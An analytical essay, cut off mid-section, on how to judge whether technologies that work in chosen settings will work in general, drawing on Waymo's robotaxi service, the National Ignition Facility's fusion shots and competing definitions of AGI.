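# Narrow Deployment and General Capability: How to Judge Whether a Technology That Works in Some Settings Will Work in General

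## What it means to work in some settings but not in general

Many technologies work well in a few chosen settings years before they work everywhere, and some never get any further. Waymo, for example, carries paying passengers in driverless taxis. In September 2026 it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought its service to 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). Its cars cover 350 square miles in the San Francisco Bay Area (KALW, *Waymo expands service in South Bay*, 2026). Yet on 23 November 2026 the company suspended its whole Bay Area service because forecasters expected heavy rain and flooding. Several of its taxis had stalled in the rain the week before (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026).

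Human drivers should stay out of flooded streets too, but one who sees the water can usually turn round and try another road, while Waymo stopped serving the entire region. Its cars carry passengers around San Francisco with no driver, but the company does not trust them to do so in a bad storm. How much we can infer about driving in general from those driverless trips depends partly on what we mean by a few words that people tend to use loosely.

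### The terms

- A *task* is the job that the technology has to do, such as taking a passenger from one address to another.
- A *setting* is the place, conditions and users in which a technology operates. San Francisco on a dry night is one setting, and San Francisco in a flood is another.
- A *demonstration* is a success under conditions chosen by the people who built the system. They pick the route and the hour, and if it goes badly they can try again.
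- A *narrow deployment* is regular real use, limited to chosen settings. Customers now decide when and where to travel, which makes this better evidence than a demonstration, but the company still draws the boundary.
- *General capability* means doing the task to a stated standard in all the settings the claim covers, without new development for each.

The last few words of that definition matter because a company that needs a year of new engineering for every city could operate in a hundred cities and still have only a hundred narrow deployments. Generality also depends on the claim. "Our cars can drive anywhere in Phoenix" and "our cars can drive anywhere" are both general claims, but the second is far harder to meet.

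### Three gaps between narrow and general

A system that works in its chosen settings can fall short elsewhere for at least three reasons, and fixing one may not help with the others.

A technology that works in some settings may meet a situation that its builders did not prepare it for. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected the water, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled the driving software in 3,791 vehicles, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) it filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. While engineers worked on a lasting remedy, Waymo restricted where and when the cars could run, to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. Such restrictions work only if somebody knows in time that a flood is likely. A month later, in Atlanta, a downpour trapped another empty car before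 the National Weather Service had issued any warning and before Waymo's own triggers took effect, as FOX 5 Atlanta reported in *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

The second gap is in familiar situations that the system usually handles but where it still fails too often. Construction zones are an ordinary part of freeway driving, yet Waymo paused its highway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle them, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). In November California barred the cars from its freeways because of continuing incidents, including some in construction zones, according to CBS News's *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. A failure rate that no single passenger would notice can still be too high for a fleet. If one trip in 10,000 ended with a car stopped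 somewhere dangerous, someone who rode twice every working day would wait about twenty years, on average, to see it happen, while a fleet making 50,000 trips a day would average five such stops daily.

Some systems work only with human support, special equipment or money that can't be scaled up. Human support here means people, remote or on site, who help a system that its makers describe as automatic. In December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and that Saturday they crossed more than 7,000 of them. But a car sometimes sends a request for a confirmation check before it moves. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that these requests, which usually arrive a few at a time, came together during the blackout and formed a backlog, and that waiting cars added to the jams. Waymo had set up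 the checks when its fleet was smaller, and said afterwards that it was refining them to match its current scale. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated that poor handling of the queue may have made the delays worse than a shortage of helpers alone would explain.

The blackout also shows that one event can involve more than one gap, since a citywide loss of signals is an unusual situation and also strains the support staff. Identifying which gap caused the failure still matters, because progress on one may not help with another. With thousands more miles of dry-weather driving, a car may become more reliable on roads it knows while its engineers learn very little about floods.

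### Driving

Engineers describe a driving system by how much of the driving it does and by where it can do it. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, defines six levels in *J3016* (2021):

| Level | Who does what | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | A person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking | Anywhere a person can drive |
| 1, driver assistance | A person drives; the system either steers or controls speed | Within set limits |
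| 2, partial automation | The system steers and controls speed; a person watches the road and supervises throughout | Within set limits |
| 3, conditional automation | The system drives; a person must be ready to take over when it asks | Within set limits |
| 4, high automation | The system drives and, if something goes wrong, gets the car to a safe stop by itself | Within set limits |
| 5, full automation | As at level 4 | Anywhere a typically skilled person could reasonably drive |

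The "set limits" are the system's *operating domain* (engineers say "operational design domain"), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and hours in which its makers designed it to work. Inside that domain, a level 4 car needs no human driver. If it is about to leave the domain, or if a part fails, it has to reach a safe state without help, for instance by pulling on to the shoulder. A level 5 car has no such limits and can drive on any road in its region of the world, at any hour and in any weather that an ordinary driver could manage.

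That requirement expressly excludes white-out snow, glare ice and flooded roads, because people cannot manage them either. A level 5 car would still have to stop safely and wait for the conditions to clear. By that standard, Waymo's car failed in April because it drove on instead of stopping.

A higher automation level does not necessarily mean a more capable system. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at level 4 for decades, while a level 3 system that copes with open traffic in bad weather is much harder to build. SAE International therefore wants descriptions to give both the level and the operating domain, and objects to the phrase "full automation" for a level 4 service inside one city centre. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively determine the level. Waymo's service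 usually counts as level 4, but Smith says a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for remote help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

### Fusion

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. The usual fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, whose nuclei combine to form helium and a fast neutron. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to reach about 100 million degrees before enough of them collide hard enough to join. The National Ignition Facility in California reaches this temperature by firing 192 laser beams at a target that holds a tiny capsule of fuel. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs the facility, reports that a shot on 7 April 2025 set a record by releasing 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a fusion gain of about 4.

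The 8.6 megajoules equals 2.4 kilowatt-hours, enough to run an electric oven for an hour or two. Moses explained in *The Path To Inertial Fusion Energy*, written when the facility was new, that a power plant would have to repeat the shot 10 to 20 times a second, with a laser that turns about 10% of its electricity into light. The existing laser fires a few times a day at about 0.5% efficiency. *How Inertial Fusion Energy Works*, an older page from the same laboratory, estimates that a plant would also use about a million targets a day, at around 25 cents each.

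Even the record shot was hard on the machine. In February 2026 the facility's director, Brunton, told users in *National Ignition Facility Update* that debris had damaged the optics and that staff had temporarily capped the laser at 1.9 megajoules. While the cap was in place, the facility could not have repeated the record shot at full energy.

### Artificial intelligence

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. It played only Go, so its domain was easy to state. A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, accepts any request a person can put into words, whether for a poem, a tax calculation or a computer program.

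The limits of a language model are harder to find than those of a robotaxi service. Waymo publishes a map of its service area, and a passenger cannot book a trip that ends outside it. A language model will usually produce an answer whether or not the task is one it does well, so only measurement across many kinds of task can show how often its answers meet a stated standard.

Developers also fit such models to single jobs. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reports that researchers there gave a hand-drawn diagram of a fuel capsule and a request in plain words to a tool built on a specially trained language model. The tool produced the simulation files, ran thousands of simulations and generated a new target design. This is a real result in a difficult subject, but in the terms above it is a demonstration, because the team chose the job and trained the model for it. It doesn't show how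 the same model would do on a colleague's problem in another field.

### Two opposite errors

The first error is to treat a successful deployment as proof that a technology works in general. Companies deploy their systems where they expect them to do well, so a good record there probably overstates how well the systems would do elsewhere. Decades of driverless airport shuttles showed that closed tracks were manageable, but gave almost no information about city streets. A taxi service in open traffic is much stronger evidence, because Waymo cannot control other drivers, cyclists or power outages. How much stronger depends on how closely the settings the service leaves out resemble those it covers.

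The opposite error is to treat a deployment's limits as proof that the technology will not work in general. Some limits are unrelated to what the technology can do. SAE International notes that a maker may narrow an operating domain for reasons of revenue or risk, and a car able to drive on every road in the United States would still count as level 5 if the law kept it out of Canada. Limits can also loosen or tighten over time. Waymo added three cities in September 2026, then withdrew from freeways in every state in November, after California's order. Neither change is enough to predict where the service will operate in five years.

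Both errors begin with a true observation and skip the work between it and the conclusion. That work goes best in a fixed order, with the claim first, because there is no telling whether an omission or a failure matters until the claim is clear:

1. State the claim: which task, in which settings, to what standard and by what date.
2. List what the present deployment leaves out, and count the people who support it.
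3. Look for tests in settings that played no part in building or tuning the system.
4. Count the rare failures, and check whether there has been enough use to reveal them.
5. List the parts that a complete system needs and that nobody has yet made work.
6. Measure how broad the capability is across different kinds of task.
7. Check how earlier forecasts about this technology, and about comparable ones, turned out.
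8. Give a probability that the claim will come true by its date.

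## Stating the general problem so that it can be judged solved

Suppose a company announces that driverless taxis will be "solved" by 2030. When 2030 comes, taxis are running without drivers, but they avoid some streets. Observers may disagree about whether the company was right, and more evidence won't settle the matter because they disagree about what it promised. To avoid such disputes, people need to agree before the results come in on what forecasters call *resolution criteria*, the written conditions under which a forecast counts as right or wrong.

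### Seven parts of a checkable claim

1. *The task.* Write down the job and what counts as finishing it. Small differences in wording can move a forecast by decades. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, cites expert surveys whose median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Many readers would take those for the same event.
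2. *The settings.* Name the places, conditions and users. Otherwise the people who made the claim can choose the settings afterwards, and they will probably choose the ones where things went well.
3. *The performance standard.* Say how often the system must succeed and how badly it may fail. If the comparison is with people, say which people. "Better than a human" could mean better than a typical adult, a graduate or a specialist, and a system might pass the first test and fail the last.
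4. *The human support allowed.* Without a limit, a car that needs advice from remote staff every few miles counts the same as one that never needs any.
5. *The cost.* Engineers can often make something work at a price nobody would pay. If a claim about fusion power doesn't mention the price of the electricity, a plant with no willing customers could make it come true.
6. *The deadline.* Give a date, and say whether a first success by that date is enough or the system must have run for a year. "Within a few years" can never be wrong, because the few years can always start again.
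7. *Who decides.* Name the judge, the evidence they will use and what happens if that evidence is missing. A company that judges its own claim may still judge correctly, but Aguilera Briones argues that its stake in the answer makes its verdict less suitable as a public standard.

One way to test a draft is to invent some borderline outcomes and ask two people who disagree about the technology to judge them. Did the taxi complete the trip by itself if a remote worker told it which lane to take? Did it reach the address if it stopped round the corner? Where their verdicts differ, the draft needs another line. It also helps to agree how to handle later changes. Aguilera Briones prefers revisions that apply only to future results, since a threshold that people can move after seeing the results doesn't test anything.

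### When the words change meaning

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) grades predictions that he published on 1 January 2018 and has promised to review every year until 2050. He keeps the original wording and adds comments beside it.

"Self driving car", Brooks writes, originally meant a car with no driver, either on board or remote. People imagined a family car that would take them wherever they asked. Today the phrase means a taxi service that feels like Uber or Lyft but has no driver in the car. "Flying car" used to mean a vehicle that could both drive on roads and fly, and now means an electric helicopter that carries passengers between fixed landing sites. He expects the meaning of "humanoid robot" to change too, as makers replace the legs with wheels and keep the name.

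This can happen without anyone lying. A company finds that it can't yet build what it promised, builds something easier, and keeps the name that customers and investors know. Anyone who then checks an old forecast by the name alone may count it as correct when its first readers would not have.

Brooks marks predictions as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. In January 2025 he added a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have happened much sooner than he expected, although companies didn't deliver what people were expecting. In most of these cases, a machine appears to work on its own, but people step in when it gets stuck, and the company doesn't disclose their role.

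The category matters most for Brooks's 2018 prediction that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a restricted area. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. But he did not count it as such a service, for two reasons.

One reason was the remote staff who advise the cars. The companies don't publish how often the cars need this help, but Brooks says people generally believe it is every few miles. He thinks this matters commercially as well as technically, because the point of removing the driver was to stop paying for one. His other reason was where the cars pick up and drop off passengers. He took two dozen Waymo rides in 2025, and says the car chooses where to collect him and rarely drops him right at his house.

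Critics think Brooks is protecting his score. In a Hacker News discussion of his list, which calvinfo posted as *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a commenter called bhelkey accused him of "rules lawyering", meaning that he twists the wording until he wins. According to bhelkey, Waymo drove about 10,000 miles per disengagement in California in 2024, and a car that needs a human that rarely is surely self-driving. Another commenter, strange_quark, replied that a disengagement is a full return to manual control, so the figure leaves out remote advice, and that companies keep the rate of remote advice secret. bhelkey then agreed that a car needing help every 10 to 20 minutes would not count as self-driving. So they mostly disagreed about the rate of remote advice, which neither of them could look up.

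The other example in the thread reflects worse on Brooks. He had predicted that no robot would soon be able to find its way around the clutter in a US home, even in a laboratory demonstration. When small four-legged robots appeared that could cross such a floor, he excluded them because they were unsafe near children and couldn't do anything useful after crossing it. As bhelkey pointed out, neither condition was in the prediction. Defenders answered that the robots scramble over clutter instead of going around it. That argument is better because it relies on the prediction's original wording, but Brooks didn't make it.

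The charge has some merit. A "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event happens early, so its author always benefits from a strict definition of the event, while a company that promises something *by* a date benefits from a loose one. Brooks also added his new category in the same update in which he had to decide about Waymo, so he changed the criteria when he already knew the result.

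His earlier marking counts in his favour, though. In January 2024 he refused to call Cruise's taxis driverless because Cruise, a rival that has since closed, had admitted that people intervened a few per cent of the time. He was marking a prediction that a more limited taxi service would arrive no earlier than 2021. Counting Cruise's 2023 service would have been consistent with that prediction, so he gained nothing by being strict.

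The 2018 wording can't settle the dispute. Brooks wrote "arbitrary", so the complaint about drop-off points is fair, although he never specified how close to the address a car had to stop. He also didn't specify how much remote help a "driverless" taxi could use. The fairest judgment is therefore that the prediction was wrong by about eight years if "driverless" means nobody in the car, and is still open if it means nobody helping. Brooks makes a similar distinction for another prediction, that such services will not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, adding that even the "watered down version" with remote operators won't get there in time.

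### What would count as general AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has never had one agreed meaning. An imaginary machine helps show how far apart the definitions are. It does any desk job as well as a good professional because its builders trained it extensively on each one. But it can't learn anything new, and whatever a user teaches it is gone the next day.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they make the range as wide as they can. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, from a coin-guessing game to chess, provided that a computer program could describe it. The agent's score is

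Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment and the sum runs over all the environments. V is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

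Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because it does well in one lightly weighted environment and badly nearly everywhere else. A crude program that only remembers which actions have led to reward would score higher. The imaginary office machine would get a score too, but Legg and Hutter set no pass mark, and nobody can calculate the score exactly because K is not computable. Their measure could rank machines in theory, but it can't be used to determine whether general AI has arrived. The ranking also depends on giving simple environments more weight, a choice that *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects.

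*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill alone reveals little about a system's intelligence, because developers can produce skill at a task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet instead looks at how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. The office machine would do poorly by this measure because it acquires no new skills. Chollet accepts, however, that performance on a task is the right measure when that task is all anyone wants from the system, as when a bank only needs its loan forms processed.

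*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme, which rates performance in five steps, from "emerging" (equal to or slightly better than an unskilled person) to "superhuman" (better than everyone), and classes each system as narrow or general. The "competent" level, at least as good as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, is closest to most earlier ideas of AGI. A system qualifies if it can do the tasks, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

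Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or say what share of them a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high but probably below 100%. This makes it unclear whether the office machine counts as general. Its work is good enough, but they call the ability to learn new tasks a prerequisite for generality, although they later leave open whether any particular task should be compulsory. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a further criticism, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that generality comes in degrees and that a choice between "narrow" and "general" is too coarse.

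*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does set a pass mark. It defines an AGI as a system that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, including reasoning, vision and working memory, each worth 10%, and only a score of 100% counts as AGI. The office machine could get 90% at most, because it cannot store new long-term memories, which is one of the ten abilities. GPT-5 scored zero on that ability in 2025. Physical skills and economic value are not on the list, so a system could reach 100% without being able to cook a meal or replace a worker.

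A single percentage can also hide a large gap. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 full marks in four areas of general knowledge and zero in the fifth, culture. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares two ways of combining those marks. The ordinary average is 80 out of 100. The geometric mean, which multiplies the five marks and takes the fifth root, is 6.3, and it would be 0 if the zero mark were not replaced with a tiny positive number. Both methods give 100 to a system with full marks in every area, but the choice between them matters to anyone who takes 80% to mean that the goal is almost reached.

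*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) proposes dropping the term AGI. It argues that a useful goal has to be achievable, internally consistent and measurable, and that every popular definition of AGI fails at least one of these tests. For example, no machine with finite resources could do well in all of Legg and Hutter's environments. The paper also argues that definitions modelled on people don't describe general intelligence, because people are specialists. Even Magnus Carlsen plays chess badly by a computer's standards. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

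The replacement Goldfeder and colleagues propose is a system that can learn to outdo humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. The office machine fails this definition too. Goldfeder and colleagues don't say how fast is fast enough, and they leave "useful" for others to define, so a forecaster would have to specify both before anyone could judge the claim.

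The definitions disagree in the same way when applied to real systems. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to judge the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim could pass if AGI means doing well on a chosen set of tasks. It failed under Chollet's approach and that of Hendrycks and colleagues, while the systems counted as "emerging" under the DeepMind scheme. Under a definition based on economic value, the claim could not be judged without data on how far AI had replaced workers. AI has improved a great deal since, so some of these results may have changed, but a claim that AGI has arrived still means little until the speaker picks a definition.

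### Three versions of "driverless taxis are solved"

The table gives the seven parts of a loose, a middle and a strict version of the same claim. The numbers are examples, and another author could reasonably choose different ones.

| Part | Loose | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Carry paying members of the public with no driver on board | The same, between any two addresses the passenger chooses | The same as the middle version |
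| Settings | Part of one large US city, in conditions the company chooses | All of San Francisco, at any hour, including in heavy rain | Every US public road, whenever an ordinary driver could manage it |
| Standard | The public can book rides | Stops within 50 metres of the address on 95% of trips; no more injury crashes per mile than human drivers | The same as the middle version, in every state |
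| Human support | No limit | Remote advice at most once per 100 miles, on average | No more than a taxi with a driver gets |
| Cost | No limit | Fares at most 20% above those of taxis with drivers | Fares no higher than those of taxis with drivers, and the company makes a profit |
| Deadline | True on 1 December 2026 | True throughout November 2026 | True on 1 December 2026 |
| Who decides | Anyone with the booking app | A state regulator, from the company's records | An independent auditor with full access to the records |

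Waymo's service in any one large city is enough to satisfy the loose version. The November storm that closed its Bay Area service doesn't change that, because the loose version lets the company choose the conditions.

The middle version requires service in heavy rain throughout November, so the storm closure alone makes it false. Brooks's experience suggests that the 50-metre limit might be a problem too. The limit on remote advice would be the hardest condition to check from outside, so the table assigns this check to a regulator who can demand the records.

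The strict version is far from true. Solving the flooding problem would remove one obstacle to the middle version, but to meet the strict version, Waymo would still have to cover the rest of the country's roads, including freeways, and operate without remote staff.

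## Listing what a deployment leaves out: driverless taxis

To meet even the middle version of that claim, Waymo would have to drop several restrictions that its passengers rarely notice. The second step of the judgement is to list these restrictions, along with the people and equipment that keep the service running. Most of this information is public and can be found in the company's service map, regulators' permits, recall filings and local news from days when the service stopped.

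The next step is to ask, for each entry, whether the restriction is shrinking, what it would take to remove, and whether it is technical, legal or commercial. To tell whether a restriction is shrinking, it helps to compare dates at least a year apart, because a company may lift a limit in July and bring it back in November. One official decision can remove a legal limit. A commercial limit means that the company could serve a place but wouldn't earn enough there. A technical limit stays until engineers solve the underlying problem, so technical limits bear most directly on general capability.

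### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo opened to the public in Las Vegas on 14 September 2026 with a few dozen cars, according to CNA's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*. Las Vegas was its fifteenth city, two weeks after the company had counted fourteen in *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026). In November it reported "over half a million trips each week", in a statement quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo does not disclose its exact fleet size, as Herger (2026) notes in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, but a recall in June covered all 3,871 of its cars. It has opened in four more cities since then, so the fleet has probably passed 4,000.

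The trips are concentrated in a few of the cities. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports state data showing 1,528,823 rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week. If the national total was around half a million a week, the Bay Area, Los Angeles and San Diego accounted for roughly 70% of it, and the other dozen cities accounted for the rest.

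The table gives the audit for this service. Some of the classifications are judgement calls.

| Restriction or support | State in late November 2026 | Change over the past year | Main kind | What removing it would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service area | Parts of 15 cities and their suburbs | Much looser | Commercial and technical | Local testing, cars and a depot in each new place |
| Detailed maps | Waymo makes one before it opens an area | Unclear | Technical | A car that drives as well when the map is missing or wrong |
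| Weather | Pauses for severe storms; snow still under test in Denver | Tighter since May | Technical | Judging the depth of water, and driving on snow |
| Freeways | No passenger trips | Open from late 2025, closed twice since | Technical, and legal in California | Reliable responses to construction zones and emergency vehicles |
| Pick-up points | The car chooses a spot near the address; a few airports | Looser | Mixed | Airport permits, and stopping in tighter places |
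| Remote assistance | About 70 agents on duty in February | Fewer requests per mile, according to Waymo | Technical | Cars that can settle doubtful cases alone |
| Roadside help | Recovery crews, tow trucks and sometimes the police | Unclear | Technical | Cars that don't strand themselves |
| Depots | Staff clean, charge and repair the cars | Growing with the fleet | Commercial | Automatic cleaning, charging and repair |

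### Where the cars go

A service map doesn't show why the service ends where it does. In California, Waymo is allowed to operate in a much larger area than it serves, so the law is mostly not the reason. In November 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, extended Waymo's permit to the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). Waymo serves 350 of the Bay Area's about 7,000 square miles of land. Nevada also permits a larger service than Waymo runs there, allowing it up to 1,000 cars in the county around Las Vegas, according to Clubic's *Waymo débarque à Las Vegas avec ses taxis sans conducteur*.

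Much of the area that Waymo leaves out of its Bay Area service is hills and farmland, where a taxi would wait a long time for its next passenger. Waymo may stay out of these places for commercial reasons, although there could also be a technical limit that those reasons obscure. Excluded places with many customers are more informative, because the company probably has a reason other than money for staying out of them.

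A driverless taxi service can open in a city without serving its airport. Waymo was still testing at the Dallas and Nashville airports when it opened its service in those cities to everyone. It added the Las Vegas airport in October 2026, having already served those in Phoenix and San Francisco, according to McCarthy's *Waymo Expands Driverless Robotaxi Service to Las Vegas Airport*. Some of the delay is legal, because an airport has to give permission and find kerb space. Some is presumably technical, because Waymo tests its cars at the terminals first.

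Before Waymo opens an area, it also makes a detailed map of the streets. The car compares this map with what it senses through cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Mapping adds to the cost of each city, but it can't have slowed Waymo much, since the company opened ten cities in about ten months. How the car handles roads that have changed since they were mapped matters more, and roadworks change roads all the time.

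### Weather

Waymo tightened its weather limits while its service area grew. It added restrictions after the spring floods, according to the Los Angeles Times. In May it also paused service in Dallas and Houston ahead of storms forecast across Texas (Quartz, 2026).

The November closure in the Bay Area is harder to classify. San Francisco's mayor had been talking to Waymo for days about the coming storms and was urging everyone to avoid unnecessary travel. Waymo said it wanted to keep roads clear for emergency crews, and a careful company might well do that even if its taxis could handle the storms. But taxis had stalled the week before, closing the service for a day, so concern for emergency crews is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

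Of the fifteen cities, only Denver has long, snowy winters. Waymo (2025) announced in September 2025 that it was coming to Denver, and said its newest driving system was the product of winter driving in Michigan, upstate New York and the Sierra Nevada. It opened its Denver service to the first public riders a year later, before the snow came. In late November 2026 it was still testing its cars there in winter conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times.

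Denver would still appear on a list of cities with driverless taxis even if the service there stopped every time it snowed. Anyone who counts cities should also count the days the service ran in each one.

### Freeways

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in late 2025. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between the cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker. Waymo stopped its freeway trips and recalled the software across the fleet. Its recall filing said the cars may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo changed the software and began returning to freeways on 29 July, first in Phoenix.

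On 5 November three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, police were holding traffic back to clear debris when a Waymo car tried to pass them. Officers had to block it with their vehicles.

California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state on 11 November. Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, blamed "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" and called them an imminent hazard to the public (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The ban has no end date. To have it lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

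Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions, and called them "largely isolated incidents". The DMV pointed out that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV has the better argument here, because one incursion could be bad luck, but the same failure recurred within fourteen weeks of the cars' return, so the fix probably missed part of the problem. Nobody outside the company can work out how often the failure happens without knowing how many construction zones the cars passed without trouble.

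This restriction also shows that labels such as "legal" and "technical" can mislead. In California it is now a legal restriction, because a regulator imposed it, but its cause is technical, and lifting it would require engineering evidence. Waymo also withdrew from freeways in Arizona, Texas and Florida, where California's order has no force.

Suspending freeway rides is expensive for Waymo, which is another reason to think it would have kept them if it could. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said that airport trips are a huge fraction of the value available to the company, and that the alternative route to San Francisco's airport on surface streets is "not a lot of fun" (WPXI, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*, 2026).

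### How remote assistance works

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use the remote staff who advise their vehicles. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied that its specialists can only advise, and that a truck which gets no answer will make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, as Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. In its own letter of 17 February, Waymo described its process in more detail:

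1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently carry on.
2. Software passes the request to a free agent who has a certificate for that type of question. Some questions are easy, such as whether the cabin is clean. Others require the agent to suggest a path round an obstacle.
3. The car stays in control while the agent looks. In the vast majority of cases it settles the question itself before an answer arrives.
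4. If the car still needs help, the agent's answer reaches it, on average within seconds of the request.
5. The car checks the advice against what it senses, and may follow, delay or reject it. In an example that Waymo gives, a car put off taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.
6. The agent goes back to the pool and waits for the next request, which may come from any car in the fleet.

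Nobody steers Waymo's cars remotely. The company has built a tool that would let a remote agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but by February nobody had used it outside training.

In the fifth step's check, a car can reject a path if its sensors detect something in the way, but a false statement about the scene is harder to catch. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

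Waymo's figure of "approximately 70" agents, which has caused some confusion, is the number on duty worldwide at any given time, not the number employed. Waymo confirms in *Advice, not control* (2026) that the figure includes the Event Response Team, the senior US staff who deal with collisions, police and towing. About half of the agents work in the United States and half in the Philippines. Keeping 70 desks staffed day and night takes nearly 300 people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays or sickness.

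At the time, Waymo had about 3,000 cars, which drove more than four million miles a week. That is about 43 cars for each agent on duty, and about 340 miles for each hour an agent worked.

These numbers help with the dispute between Brooks and his critics over how often the cars need advice. If cars got an answer every three miles, each agent would have to give one every 32 seconds, round the clock. That is barely possible, so "every few miles" is probably too often for answers, though it could be right for requests. At one answer per 100 miles, the limit in the middle version of the claim, each agent would give three or four an hour and be idle for most of the shift, even allowing for some spare capacity for busy periods. The true rate may well lie between these two, but the estimate is rough because agents also do other work, such as dealing with crashes.

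Only the companies can replace this guesswork with a number, and all seven refused to give Markey one. Waymo called its figures trade secrets and argued that the raw number of requests isn't material, because the cars resolve most of them alone. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but it doesn't apply to Markey's other question, which was how often a human answer changes what the car does. Waymo also wrote that requests per mile have fallen materially over time, which would be good evidence of progress if the company had included figures.

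An average also leaves out the times when the most cars need help. One agent can look after 43 cars because the cars rarely need help at the same moment. During the San Francisco blackout many did, and Waymo eventually paused the service, told the cars to park and brought them back to their depots in waves. Its main remedy was to give the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out.

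That should help with the next blackout. Another event that confuses many cars at once, such as an earthquake, could create a similar backlog of different questions. Smith also noticed in pictures from that Saturday that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, someone may have to move the cars in the right order, which is hard if the system handles each car separately.

### The people on the ground

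Remote agents are a small part of the workforce. Waymo's letter to Markey also lists test drivers, mechanics, electricians, security guards and the people who get cars ready for passengers. For *Cleaning Up Poop* (2026), Reist interviewed a depot worker whose job includes cleaning up feces. A taxi driver does many of these chores between fares, so a driverless service needs someone else to do them.

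The cars also have to reach those depots. Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger, according to Hubbard. Taxi drivers cover plenty of empty miles too, so the figure doesn't prove that the service is inefficient, but it does mean that total miles overstate the transport delivered.

Helpers who don't work for the company are easy to forget. By December 2025, Waymo had trained more than 25,000 first responders, such as police officers and firefighters, to deal with its cars. The officers on Interstate 280 were part of Waymo's human support for a few minutes and, according to Freedom Bunker, had no communication with the company while they helped.

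If a claim includes a cost or a limit on human support, the cleaners and the police officers belong in the total.

### How a new city opens

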